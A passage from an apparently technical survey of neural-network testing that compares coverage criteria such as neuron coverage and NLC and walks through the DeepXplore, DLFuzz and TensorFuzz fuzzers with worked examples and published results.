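Yuan and colleagues argue that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for measuring coverage. The activations of neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, and most criteria ignore this. Suppose one test suite gives two neurons activations of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), and another gives (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). Both suites have the same NC and k-multisection coverage, and merging the suites raises neither score, although the merged suite contains twice as many combinations of activations.

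Their own criterion, NLC, uses the covariance matrix of each layer. The covariance of neurons i and j is the average, over all test inputs, of (aᵢ − āᵢ)(aⱼ − āⱼ), where a bar marks a neuron's mean activation. It is positive when the two neurons rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls, and for i = j it is the ordinary variance. NLC adds up the absolute values:

NLC = Σ over layers of Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)|.

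This measure has no threshold to choose and no upper limit. For inputs A and B in the earlier example, it is 0.02. Adding C raises it to 0.36. The two variances contribute 0.23 and 0.02, and the two covariances contribute 0.06 each (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

However, NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs. The suite with (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) has variances of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.16, so its NLC is 0.64. Merging it with the other suite leaves the variances unchanged but reduces the covariance to zero, so NLC drops to 0.32 even though the merged suite exercises more combinations. Because NLC adds absolute covariances, it is higher when neurons move together, which is odd for a measure of variety.

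Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, make the same criticism of NLC, that its score can fall as tests are added. They also object that the score depends on the order of the tests. The second objection applies to a variant that Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, call NLC+. It accepts an input only if the input makes the covariance matrix larger, which prevents the score from falling but makes the order matter. If one neuron's activations arrive as 0, 1 and 0.5, the variance after the first two is 0.25, and NLC+ rejects the third because it would lower the variance. If they arrive as 0, 0.5 and 1, NLC+ accepts all three and the final variance is 0.17.

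Causality-aware coverage, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how many of the network's connections an analyst could detect from the activations alone. As Ren and colleagues describe the procedure, it handles a connection from neuron x to neuron y as follows:

1. For every other neuron vᵢ that feeds y, compute αᵢ = |cov(vᵢ, x)| / Σⱼ |cov(vⱼ, x)|, which is larger for neurons that vary closely with x.
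2. Shrink each vᵢ to (1 − αᵢ)vᵢ and recompute y.
3. Run a statistical test of whether x and the recomputed y are independent. If they are not, the connection counts as recovered.

Coverage is the number of recovered connections divided by the total. A test suite that never changes x can't reveal what x does, so x's connections stay uncovered. Step 2 is meant to stop y from appearing to depend on x merely because both vary with some other neuron. But the αᵢ always sum to 1, so the correction is weak in a wide layer. If 100 neurons are equally correlated with x, step 2 shrinks each by only 1%.

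### Too coarse or too fine

Every input that a fuzzer keeps must cover at least one new item, so it can keep at most as many inputs as there are items. For NC, the limit is the number of neurons, which is 52 for the small digit reader LeNet-1. For k-multisection coverage with k = 1,000, the limit for the same network is 52,000.

In practice, neuron coverage (NC) approaches its maximum after only a few inputs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random MNIST images brought an MNIST classifier close to 100% NC. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes a case in which two images were enough for LeNet-1, because most of its neurons are active on most inputs.

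This is expected when many neurons fire often. If every neuron were active on 31% of images, as the average neuron in LeNet-5 was, ten random images would cover 1 − 0.69¹⁰ = 98% of the neurons. Coverage grows more slowly with a higher threshold. With activations rescaled and a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks. At a higher threshold, however, some neurons may be nearly impossible to activate, so Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks when they measured how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage.

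Very fine criteria fail in the opposite way. Odena and Goodfellow point out that if every new activation vector counted as new coverage, almost every input would qualify. Top-k patterns come close to this on large networks, as the figures from Ma and colleagues show:

| Measure | LeNet-5, 10,000 MNIST images | ResNet-50, 5,000 ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 43.0% |
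| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 37.2% | 22.8% |
| Boundary | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Strong activation | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Top-1 coverage | 49.3% | 26.8% |
| Top-1 patterns | 1,136 | 4,999 |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,684 | 4,999 |

On ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns even with k = 1. A pattern covers all the layers, so the possibilities for each layer multiply. Even if the most active neuron in each of 25 layers were always one of just two, there would be 2²⁵ possible patterns, or about 34 million.

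Both failures leave a fuzzer unable to use coverage to pick out the inputs worth mutating again. Once NC is full, the fuzzer discards every further input, and if every input counts as new, it keeps them all.

Odena and Goodfellow chose the distance measure to avoid both extremes. They reject neuron boundary coverage because they say a few examples can easily exercise all of it. The table contradicts this, at least for ordinary images, because 10,000 of them reached less than a tenth of LeNet-5's boundary regions. A fuzzer that adds strong noise might reach more of them, but it couldn't reach regions below zero in a ReLU layer.

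Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, count only the neurons that matter most to a decision. They work back from the output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, and take the most important neurons in every layer as the input's decision path. They group similar paths from the training data into clusters and compare each new input with its cluster. An input adds coverage if its path is different enough, or if the neurons on a similar path have different activations. The tester has to choose the number of clusters, which determines how fine the measure is.

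### Memory and computing time

Finer criteria also tend to need more memory and computing time. Ren and colleagues worked out how both grow, excluding the time to run the network. In the table, m is the number of neurons, nᵢ the width of layer i, e the number of connections, s the number of test inputs and r the number of training inputs. The table omits most constant factors.

| Criterion | Memory | Time |
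|---|---|---|
| NC | m | s·m |
| k-multisection | k·m | s·k·m + r·m |
| Boundary and strong activation | m | s·m + r·m |
| Top-k coverage | m | s·Σ nᵢ log nᵢ |
| Sign-sign | m + e | s²·m² |
| NLC | Σ nᵢ² | s·Σ nᵢ² |

The r·m terms come from the single pass over the training data that finds each neuron's range. A program could avoid the factor k in the time for k-multisection coverage, because one division finds which section an activation falls in.

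Sign-sign coverage is slow because it compares pairs of inputs. For LeNet-5 and 10,000 images, s²·m² is about 7 trillion, while s·m is 2.7 million. The amount of computation for NLC depends mainly on layer width. A layer of 4,096 neurons has a covariance matrix with 16.8 million entries, and doubling the width quadruples the number of entries. Causality-aware coverage needs similar matrices, but Ren and colleagues compute it for only three layers because earlier work had found three to be enough.

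According to Yuan and colleagues, the number of steps needed to compute the likelihood and distance versions of surprise adequacy for each new input is the number of training inputs times the number of neurons. With 60,000 training images and a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is 60 million steps per input. TensorFuzz has a similar but smaller problem, since an exact search would compare each new vector with every stored one. It uses an approximate search to save time.

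Ren and colleagues identify two criteria whose computation grows exponentially. One is combinatorial coverage, which checks whether every group of t neurons in a layer has shown every combination of on and off. A layer of n neurons has n!/(t!(n − t)!) such groups, each with 2ᵗ combinations. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has 19,800 combinations when t = 2 and about 63 million when t = 4. The other is path coverage, which checks the same for chains of k neurons in consecutive layers. Four layers of 100 neurons have 100⁴ chains with 2⁴ combinations each, or 1.6 billion combinations in total. The exponential growth comes from the size of the group or chain, so the criteria are practical for pairs but soon become impractical as the groups or chains get larger.

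Running times also depend on how the coverage calculation is coded. Yuan and colleagues found that tests guided by the earlier criteria spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, mostly because the published programs used slow loops over neurons. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

### The assumption behind the criteria

All of these criteria assume that undiscovered errors are more likely where activations have not yet been exercised. This is easy to justify for ordinary code, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. The argument is weaker for networks, because a ReLU neuron that stays at 0 still takes part in the calculation when the next layer includes that 0 in its sum. Yuan and colleagues also point out that an inactive neuron can affect the prediction. The error may even be that the neuron stayed inactive when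 it should have activated, and NC doesn't count testing that case toward coverage.

Pei and colleagues support the assumption with an imaginary network that tells faces from cars, in which one neuron detects noses and another detects the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, ordinary photographs are unlikely to reveal the error, because they rarely activate both neurons together. NC wouldn't reveal it either, because a photograph of a face activates the nose neuron and one of a red car activates the colour neuron, so both count as covered without a photograph of a clown. The example supports measuring combinations of neurons, the kind of measurement for which the effort grows fastest.

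An input can produce new activity without causing an error. A very bright photograph may push many neurons beyond their training range, yet the network may still give the right answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage doesn't necessarily reveal new defects. Testing whether added coverage helps find errors would require comparing inputs that add coverage with inputs that differ just as much from their seeds but add none, to see which group produces more errors.

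## Searching for disagreement with gradients: DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage (NC) and disagreement between networks into one function, and uses its gradient to decide how to change an input. DLFuzz does much the same with a single network. Both tools need access to the weights.

### DeepXplore's search, step by step

The tester supplies at least two networks trained for the same task and a set of unlabelled seeds. DeepXplore then runs this loop:

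1. Take a seed x that every network assigns to the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random and call it network j. The search will try to change its answer while the other networks keep theirs.
3. Pick at random a neuron n that no saved test has activated.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective (given below) with respect to the input.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the next input will satisfy the constraints, such as pixel values between 0 and 255.
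6. Multiply the adjusted gradient by a step size s and add it to x.
7. If network j's answer now differs from the others', save x as a difference-inducing input, record the neurons it activated and go back to step 1 with the next seed. Otherwise, go back to step 3 and continue from the new x.

DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until the saved inputs reach a level of NC that the tester has chosen. The objective that Pei and colleagues maximize is

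obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks on the original answer, and the second pushes network j away from it. The weight λ₁ sets the balance between those two terms, and λ₂ sets how much the search cares about activating a new neuron.

The first term makes this different from an ordinary adversarial attack. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too, but DeepXplore's objective falls whenever the other networks also become less confident in c. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* quotes an exchange in which Pei and colleagues confirm that they want errors that do not transfer between networks. The search therefore steers away from mistakes that all the networks share.

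### A worked example

For example, two models might each take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output the probability of "yes". Model A outputs σ(2x₁ + x₂) and model B outputs σ(x₁ + 2x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A model predicts "yes" when its output is above 0.5, which happens when the sum inside its brackets is above zero. At the seed (1, 1), both sums are 3, so both models output σ(3) = 0.953.

Suppose the search picks B as the model to push away, with λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term. The objective is then A − B. The slope of σ at 3 is 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045, so by the chain rule

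∇A = 0.045 · (2, 1), ∇B = 0.045 · (1, 2), ∇(A − B) = 0.045 · (1, −1).

The first step therefore increases x₁ and decreases x₂ by the same amount. Points in this direction have the form (1 + t, 1 − t), where A's sum is 3 + t and B's is 3 − t. B's answer changes once t is greater than 3, so the models disagree at every point past (4, −2) on this line.

The search never gets that far along the line, because it recomputes the gradient after each step. Once B's sum is lower than A's, B is on a steeper part of σ, so ∇B becomes larger than ∇A. The search subtracts ∇B, and the path bends towards −(1, 2), the direction in which B falls fastest. With a step size of 4 it goes as follows:

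| Step | Input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 | (1.18, 0.82) | 0.960 | 0.944 |
| 2 | (1.27, 0.55) | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| 3 | (1.29, 0.09) | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| 4 | (1.17, −0.89) | 0.809 | 0.352 |

The models disagree after four steps, at a distance of 1.9 from the seed. Along the straight line, they would not have disagreed until a distance of 4.2. In a real network, the path also bends because ReLU neurons switch on and off, and each switch changes the gradient.

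A larger step isn't always faster. With a step size of 10, the third step moves the input past both models' boundaries, so both output no and agree again. The search then reverses direction, and the models don't disagree until the sixth step. Pei and colleagues warn about this kind of oscillation. In their tests on photographs, finding the first difference took 9.3 seconds on average with s = 0.01, 1.1 seconds with s = 10 and 6.7 seconds with s = 100.

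The choice of λ₁ also changes the direction of the search. With λ₁ = 2, the first gradient in the example is 0.045 · (0, −3), which leads straight down to B's boundary at (1, −0.5). With λ₁ = 0.5, it is 0.045 · (1.5, 0), and a step in that direction increases B's confidence in yes. Of the four values of λ₁ that Pei and colleagues tried, the fastest was 3 for digits, 2 for photographs and 1 for Android apps.

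The search starts slowly from seeds on which the models are very confident, because the gradient there is small. At (3, 3), both sums are 9 and the slope of σ is only 0.00012, so the first step would be about 370 times smaller than at (1, 1).

### The coverage term and ReLU

The λ₂ term can't guide the search toward activating a ReLU neuron when the sum inside the neuron is below zero, because a small change to the input leaves the output at 0. For example, the sum in max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) is −2 at the input (0, 1), so the neuron's gradient there is (0, 0) and adding the neuron to the objective doesn't change the search.

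Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in their main experiments. At that threshold, the inactive neurons in a ReLU layer are the ones that output 0, so the coverage term provides no gradient for activating them. The term can still work in layers without ReLU, or with a higher threshold, where it can increase the output of a neuron that is above 0 but below the threshold.

Giving coverage more weight slowed the search. When Pei and colleagues raised λ₂ from 0.5 to 3, the average time to the first difference rose from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds for photographs and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files. Without the coverage term, DeepXplore found more differences on digits, though the altered images were closer to their seeds.

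### Constraints on the changes

An unconstrained gradient would change each pixel by a different amount, which no change in the weather or the camera would do. Pei and colleagues found that the optimization couldn't easily handle most realistic constraints directly, so they edit the gradient before each step instead. For images they use three constraints:

- *Lighting.* Every pixel changes by the same amount. The image gets brighter if the average entry of the gradient is positive and darker if it is negative.
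- *One rectangle.* Only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The search can place the rectangle anywhere.
- *Specks of dirt.* Only the pixels in several tiny squares change, and they can only get darker. If the average gradient in a square is positive, the search leaves that square alone.

The lighting constraint discards everything in the gradient except the average of its entries. In the worked example, the entries of (1, −1) average to zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether to make the input brighter or darker. No other method could find a disagreement under this constraint either, because adding the same amount to both inputs keeps x₁ equal to x₂, where the two models are identical. An ordinary 8-bit image has only 255 brighter and 255 darker versions of this kind, so a tester could try them all without access to the weights.

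Pei and colleagues used the two occlusion constraints only to produce example images, so all their counts for image networks come from changes in lighting.

Repeated brightening can also destroy the image. If each step adds 10 brightness levels out of 255, 26 steps turn any photograph white. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the public code of DeepXplore and DeepTest for *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) and found that many of the driving scenes had become blank white images that still carried their original labels. A blank image has no correct steering angle. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 255 doesn't prevent this, because white is within that range.

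The constraints for files are stricter. Of the 545,333 yes/no features that describe an Android app, DeepXplore switches on only manifest entries with a positive gradient. It never removes an entry, because the app might need the permission that goes with it. In one example, a network classified a malicious app as harmless after DeepXplore added a Bluetooth feature and a few other entries. PDF files are represented as 135 features, such as file size and the number of fonts, and DeepXplore follows an earlier attack study's rules for how each feature may change.

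In the Foretellix exchange, Pei and colleagues say they chose image constraints that gradients can guide efficiently. They say they could only apply rotations and flips at random and hope for a disagreement. When they started from random inputs instead of real images, the search still found disagreements, but the results didn't look like real images.

### DeepXplore's results

The 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested have 132,057 neurons in total, about 95% of them in the three photograph classifiers. Each run started from 2,000 seeds chosen at random from the test data.

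| Task | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering | Three variants of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF malware | Networks with 2, 3 and 4 hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android malware | Three networks of different sizes | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

In total, DeepXplore found 24,470 differences from 30,000 seeds, or 82%. The counts measure how often the search can reach a disagreement under the constraints, starting from an ordinary input. The 82% is not an error rate, because the search keeps changing each seed until the networks disagree or it gives up. The counts also don't follow accuracy. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 get 98.59% and 98.96% of ordinary test digits right, yet DeepXplore found more than twice as many differences for LeNet-4. The Android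 networks range from 92.66% to 98.6% accuracy, and all three reached the maximum count.

DeepXplore found the first difference in about 0.2 seconds for digits, 1 second for photographs and 8 seconds for Android apps, running on a laptop with one graphics card and using the best step size for each dataset. For the same number of tests, its inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly chosen test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

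### Nearly identical models

DeepXplore works less well when the networks resemble each other. To measure this, Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1 on 60,000 digits for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared it with variants that each differed from it in one respect. They averaged the number of steps until the networks first disagreed over 100 seeds, and stopped each search after 1,000 steps.

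| What differs from the original | Steps to the first difference, as the variant differs more |
|---|---|
| 1, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training images | timeout; 616; 504; 257 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 filters per convolutional layer | 70; 54; 33; 19 |
| 5, 10, 20 or 40 training epochs | 454; 434; 349; 210 |

Pei and colleagues conclude that DeepXplore is very good at finding differences even between nearly identical networks, since it failed only when the networks were identical or their training sets differed by a single image. But when the training sets differed by 100 images, or 0.17%, the search needed 616 steps on average. That takes little time on LeNet-1, but on VGG-16, at 120 milliseconds for each prediction and gradient, it would take over a minute per seed for each network in the comparison.

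The worked example shows why similarity between the models is a problem. If A and B are identical and λ₁ = 1, A − B is zero everywhere, and so is its gradient. If B is slightly different from A, say B = σ(1.99x₁ + 1.01x₂), the first gradient at (1, 1) is 0.045 · (0.01, −0.01), a hundredth of its size in the original example. The region where the models disagree is also smaller. It lies between their two boundaries, which are lines that cross at an angle of 37 degrees in the original example and 0.3 degrees in the new one. A higher λ₁ makes the gradient larger, but mostly in a direction that pushes both models towards no.

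A timeout therefore means only that this search, which here could change only the lighting, found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. It doesn't prove that the two networks always agree.

This is a problem because developers often need to compare models that are nearly the same, such as a quantized copy and its original, or a model before and after an update. Quantization can also make gradients less useful. If the copy rounds its activations, its output changes in small jumps and is flat in between, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Later tools target these cases directly. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents DFLARE, which searches for images on which a compressed classifier disagrees with its original. *DiffGAN* (2024) generates inputs on which models with similar accuracy behave differently, mainly to help a developer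 choose between them.

### How DLFuzz works

DLFuzz has no second network to disagree with, so its objective pushes a single network away from its own original answer. Guo and colleagues maximize

obj = (c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ · (n₁ + … + nₘ).

Here c is the probability of the original class, c₁ to cₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely other classes, and n₁ to nₘ are the activations of m selected neurons. By default, k is 4 and m is 10.

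For each image, DLFuzz keeps a list of seeds, which at first holds only that image. It takes a seed from the list, selects ten neurons, computes the gradient once and adds the resulting change up to three times. If the network's answer changes, DLFuzz saves the altered image as an error and moves on to the next seed. If an altered image raises NC by enough and is still close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to the list. The required rise in NC gets smaller over time because new coverage becomes harder to find. The list works like AFL's corpus, but DLFuzz changes seeds using a gradient instead of flipping bits.

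Guo and colleagues propose four strategies for selecting the neurons:

1. Neurons that earlier tests activated often.
2. Neurons that earlier tests activated rarely.
3. Neurons with the largest weights, on the assumption that they influence other neurons most.
4. Neurons whose activation is close to the threshold, because a small change can switch them on or off.

Guo and colleagues base the first two strategies on ordinary software, where they say code that runs very often or very rarely is more likely to contain bugs. On the two networks they tested, all four strategies raised NC by more than DeepXplore did. The increases were similar, with the first strategy slightly ahead. Since the first and second strategies are opposites, their similar results suggest that the choice of neurons made little difference on those networks.

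To keep the changes invisible, Guo and colleagues limit the distance between the altered image and the original to 0.02. Their algorithm checks this limit only when it decides whether to keep an image in the list, not when it saves an error. The average distance for errors on digits was about 0.27, well over the limit. For photographs, it was between 0.010 and 0.017.

### DLFuzz compared with DeepXplore

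Guo and colleagues ran DLFuzz and DeepXplore on six of DeepXplore's networks, the three digit readers and the three photograph classifiers, with 20 random images per network. On average, DLFuzz produced 338.59% more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with changes that were 89.82% smaller, and reached 2.86% higher NC. The increase in adversarial inputs ranged from 135% on one of the digit readers (47 against 20) to 585% on VGG-16 (89 against 13).

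Most of these differences follow from how the tools work. DeepXplore moves on to the next seed as soon as it has found one difference, so it can find at most 20 in a single pass over 20 images, and on digits it found all 20. DLFuzz can save many altered versions of the same image. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 images led to an error, which would have been a fairer comparison. DLFuzz's smaller changes are also expected, because DeepXplore makes visible changes on purpose.

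DLFuzz took 20.11% less time per adversarial input than DeepXplore on average, but not on every network. The time fell from 10.5 to 3.5 seconds on VGG-16 and rose from 10.5 to 16.7 seconds on ResNet50. Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to selecting neurons from among ResNet50's 94,056, compared with 14,888 in VGG-16. A tool that ranks every neuron before each round of changes will get slower as networks grow, even if it uses only ten of them.

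### DLFuzz as an adversarial attack

Without its coverage term, DLFuzz's objective is almost the same as that of a standard attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes steps that increase the network's error on the correct label and keeps the total change to the input within a fixed limit. The usual error measure is −log c, where c is the probability of the correct class.

Suppose that DLFuzz used all the rival classes instead of the top four. Probabilities sum to 1, so the rivals would add up to 1 − c and the first part of the objective would be (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. The two gradients are then

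∇(1 − 2c) = −2∇c and ∇(−log c) = −∇c / c.

The gradients differ in length but point in exactly the same direction. With only four rival classes, the directions nearly match if those four hold almost all of the remaining probability.

DLFuzz also uses the network's own answer where PGD uses a human label, but the answer and the label are the same for any image the network classifies correctly. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) treats DLFuzz as just a way to generate adversarial examples for VGG-16. It writes the method as the same objective with a limit on the size of the change, which makes it look even more like PGD.

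DLFuzz therefore extends an ordinary attack with the coverage term and the list of altered images that it keeps for further changes. The list helps it find several errors per image. The coverage term may make each error harder to find, because it pulls the gradient away from the direction that lowers c.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested a combination of this kind by adding a term that rewards even activation across a layer's neurons to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The term raised NC, but the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without it to 53% with a weight of 1 and 35% with a weight of 100,000. These figures may not carry over to DLFuzz, because their term spreads activation over whole layers, whereas DLFuzz raises ten chosen neurons. A lower success rate could also be worth accepting if the errors were more varied. Still, the result fits an earlier argument by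 Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, that the errors reported for coverage-based tools probably come from the adversarial search and not from the coverage.

### Which neurons to raise

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, isolated the effect of neuron selection. They ran the strategies of DeepXplore and DLFuzz inside one common algorithm, which only raises the activation of ten selected neurons and has no term for changing the class. The algorithm keeps an altered image if it adds coverage and stays close to the original. They also tested completely random selection and their own tool, ADAPT. ADAPT scores neurons by 29 yes/no features, such as layer type or how often the neuron has been active, and learns during testing which features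 lead to more coverage.

They started from images that the networks classified correctly and gave each tool 10 minutes per image for LeNet-4 and an hour per image for VGG-19. The table shows their results with NC as the coverage measure. "Wrong labels" counts each pair of original image and wrong answer once.

| Neuron selection | LeNet-4: errors per image | Wrong labels | Images with an error | VGG-19: errors per image | Wrong labels | Images with an error |
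|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 192 | 38 | 17 of 20 | 1,135 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepXplore (never activated) | 30 | 26 | 14 of 20 | 695 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| DLFuzz (often activated) | 542 | 3 | 3 of 20 | 4,713 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| DLFuzz (three strategies in turn) | 424 | 33 | 16 of 20 | 2,131 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| ADAPT | 951 | 73 | 20 of 20 | 5,301 | 265 | 10 of 10 |

A raw count of errors can be misleading. On LeNet-4, DLFuzz's default strategy produced more than 10,000 errors, but they all came from altered versions of three images, and all the versions of an image got the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues explain that the most active neurons stay the same as testing goes on, so the search keeps making similar changes.

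Random selection did better than DeepXplore's strategy on both networks, by every measure in the table. Lee and colleagues ran the strategy on one network at a time and without the term for disagreement, so they did not test DeepXplore as a whole. But the results suggest that targeting neurons no test has activated is a poor way to find errors, perhaps partly because inactive ReLU neurons have zero gradient.

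Even selecting neurons at random found errors for most of the LeNet-4 images, although no part of the algorithm was designed to change the network's answer. Following the gradient of almost any group of neurons was often enough to find an error. TensorFuzz, which changes its inputs at random without using gradients, found no errors on any of the four networks Lee and colleagues tested, although it tried more altered images than ADAPT did on each one.

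## Searching by random mutation: TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter mutate inputs at random and use coverage to decide which mutated inputs to keep. They search much less efficiently than gradient-based methods, but they can look for failures that a gradient can't guide a search toward.

### When there is no gradient to follow

Odena and Goodfellow's main example is a "not a number" (NaN) output. A gradient search needs a measure of how close an input is to causing the failure, but there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary output such as 3.7 is to NaN.

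For example, a classifier might turn its class scores into probabilities by computing eᶻ for each score z and dividing by the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, eᶻ becomes infinite once z passes about 88.7, so the program divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. Careful code avoids this by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores. If the largest score is 80 and the others are far lower, the probabilities look normal and their gradient is almost zero, so the output gives no sign of which changes to the input would cause the failure. A tester could follow the gradient of z itself, but would only know to do that if they already knew about the flaw.

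Gradients are also missing in more ordinary cases. Text can't change by a fraction of a character, a network that rounds its activations has an output that stays constant between jumps, and a commercial service may return answers without exposing the weights. TensorFuzz still needs some numbers from inside the network to measure coverage, but the class scores can be enough.

Random changes become less effective than gradient steps as the input gets larger. Suppose a score is w·x, where x holds the 784 pixels of a digit image. A step of length s along the gradient raises the score by s|w|. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by s|w|/√784, or 1/28 as much, and half of such steps lower it.

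### The TensorFuzz loop

TensorFuzz follows AFL's loop closely, with a network in place of the program:

1. Start with a corpus of at least one valid input.
2. The input chooser picks entries from the corpus.
3. The mutator makes a random change to each.
4. The network processes the altered inputs in a batch and returns two sets of numbers for each one. The coverage arrays hold the activations that the tester wants to track, and the metadata arrays hold whatever the tester needs to recognize a failure.
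5. The objective function checks the metadata. If it finds a failure, TensorFuzz saves the input as a test case.
6. The coverage analyzer finds the nearest activation vector already stored. If that vector is more than a distance L away, the input joins the corpus.

The objective function is the test oracle, and the tester can replace it without changing the rest of the loop. It might check for NaN values, compare the outputs of two networks, or search generated text for forbidden words.

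For images, the mutator adds white noise, an independent random amount for each pixel, and then clips any values outside the range used in training to that range. The tester can also limit how far any pixel may move from its value in the original seed, however many mutations are applied. For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or substitutes one random character, using only characters that appear in the training data.

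Step 6 uses FLANN, an open-source library for approximate nearest-neighbour search. The fuzzer only has to check whether any stored vector lies within distance L of the new one, so Odena and Goodfellow suggest that a distance-sensitive Bloom filter could replace the search. This would be more efficient but would miss some new coverage, and they had not tried it.

### A preference for recent entries

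The input chooser picks corpus entry cₖ at time t with probability

p(cₖ, t) = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t),

where tₖ is the time at which the entry joined the corpus. Odena and Goodfellow reason that recent entries are more likely to lead to new coverage, and that this advantage fades with time. Choosing uniformly at random also worked acceptably for them, but this rule was faster.

The preference for newer entries is very strong. If one entry joins per unit of time and the corpus is large, the newest entry gets 63% of the picks, the next 23% and the third 9%. The tenth newest gets about one pick in 13,000. These shares depend heavily on the unit of time, which the paper doesn't give. If t counts mutations and a new entry arrives every ten mutations, the newest entry gets 99.995% of the picks.

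The current time t also cancels out of the formula, because every term contains the same factor e^(−t). An entry therefore loses its advantage only when newer ones arrive. If the fuzzer stops finding new coverage, it will keep mutating the same few inputs indefinitely, even though trying others would be most useful then.

### Three experiments against random search

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on three kinds of failure.

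| Failure sought | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| NaN in a digit classifier | Found in 10 of 10 runs | Found in 0 of 10 runs |
| Disagreement between 32-bit and 16-bit copies | Found for about 70% of the seeds tried | None found |
| Ten listed words from a text generator | 6 words | 1 word |

The first experiment used the digit classifier with the deliberately bad loss function. Random search tried 100,000 samples in each of its ten runs. The experiment shows that TensorFuzz can find a rare numerical failure, though the coverage measure happens to suit this failure well. If the fuzzer tracks class scores, an input with larger scores than any before it has a score vector far from every stored one, so the fuzzer keeps the input and mutates it again. This pushes the scores towards the values at which careless arithmetic breaks down.

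The comparison with random search is harder to interpret because the paper gives few details about how that search worked. If it altered only the original seeds, its changes could never accumulate, whereas TensorFuzz could build on hundreds of earlier changes. A fairer baseline would also keep altered inputs for further mutation, but choose them at random instead of by coverage.

For the second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained an ordinary digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions classified all 10,000 MNIST test images the same way. The fuzzer then searched near individual test images, measuring coverage only from the 32-bit version's activations, and changed each pixel by at most 0.4 from its original value. Random search was allowed the same number of mutations.

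Odena and Goodfellow chose the limit so that nearly all the altered images would still have an unambiguous class. The limit is loose if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the worst case, a white stroke on a black background becomes light grey (0.6) on dark grey (0.4), though random noise is very unlikely to do this across the whole image.

The disagreements are also weaker evidence of a problem with quantization than the 70% figure suggests. A standard 16-bit number is accurate to about one part in 2,000, so the copy's class scores are nearly the same as the original's. If the original gives an image a score of 10.0 for 4 and 9.0 for 9, the copy will almost certainly choose 4 too. The answers can differ only where the top two scores are almost tied, for example at 10.000 and 9.999. Random noise has already brought the original close to a mistake on such an image, and rounding only affects which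 version makes it first. A slightly larger change could make both versions give the same wrong answer, which the comparison would not detect.

The third experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare's writing to continue text one character at a time. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads text in order and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each character. TensorFuzz altered the opening text and measured coverage on the hidden state after the opening's last character. The objective function flagged any continuation that repeated a word too many times in a row or contained one of ten listed words. The fuzzer reset the random number generator before each continuation, so a given opening always produced the same text.

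After 24 hours, both methods had produced repeated words. TensorFuzz had also produced six of the listed words, while random search had produced one. Each method was run only once, so some of the difference could be luck. In a 2019 version of the paper, Odena and Goodfellow examined faults in other people's code, including broken loss functions in popular public projects.

### DeepHunter's transformations

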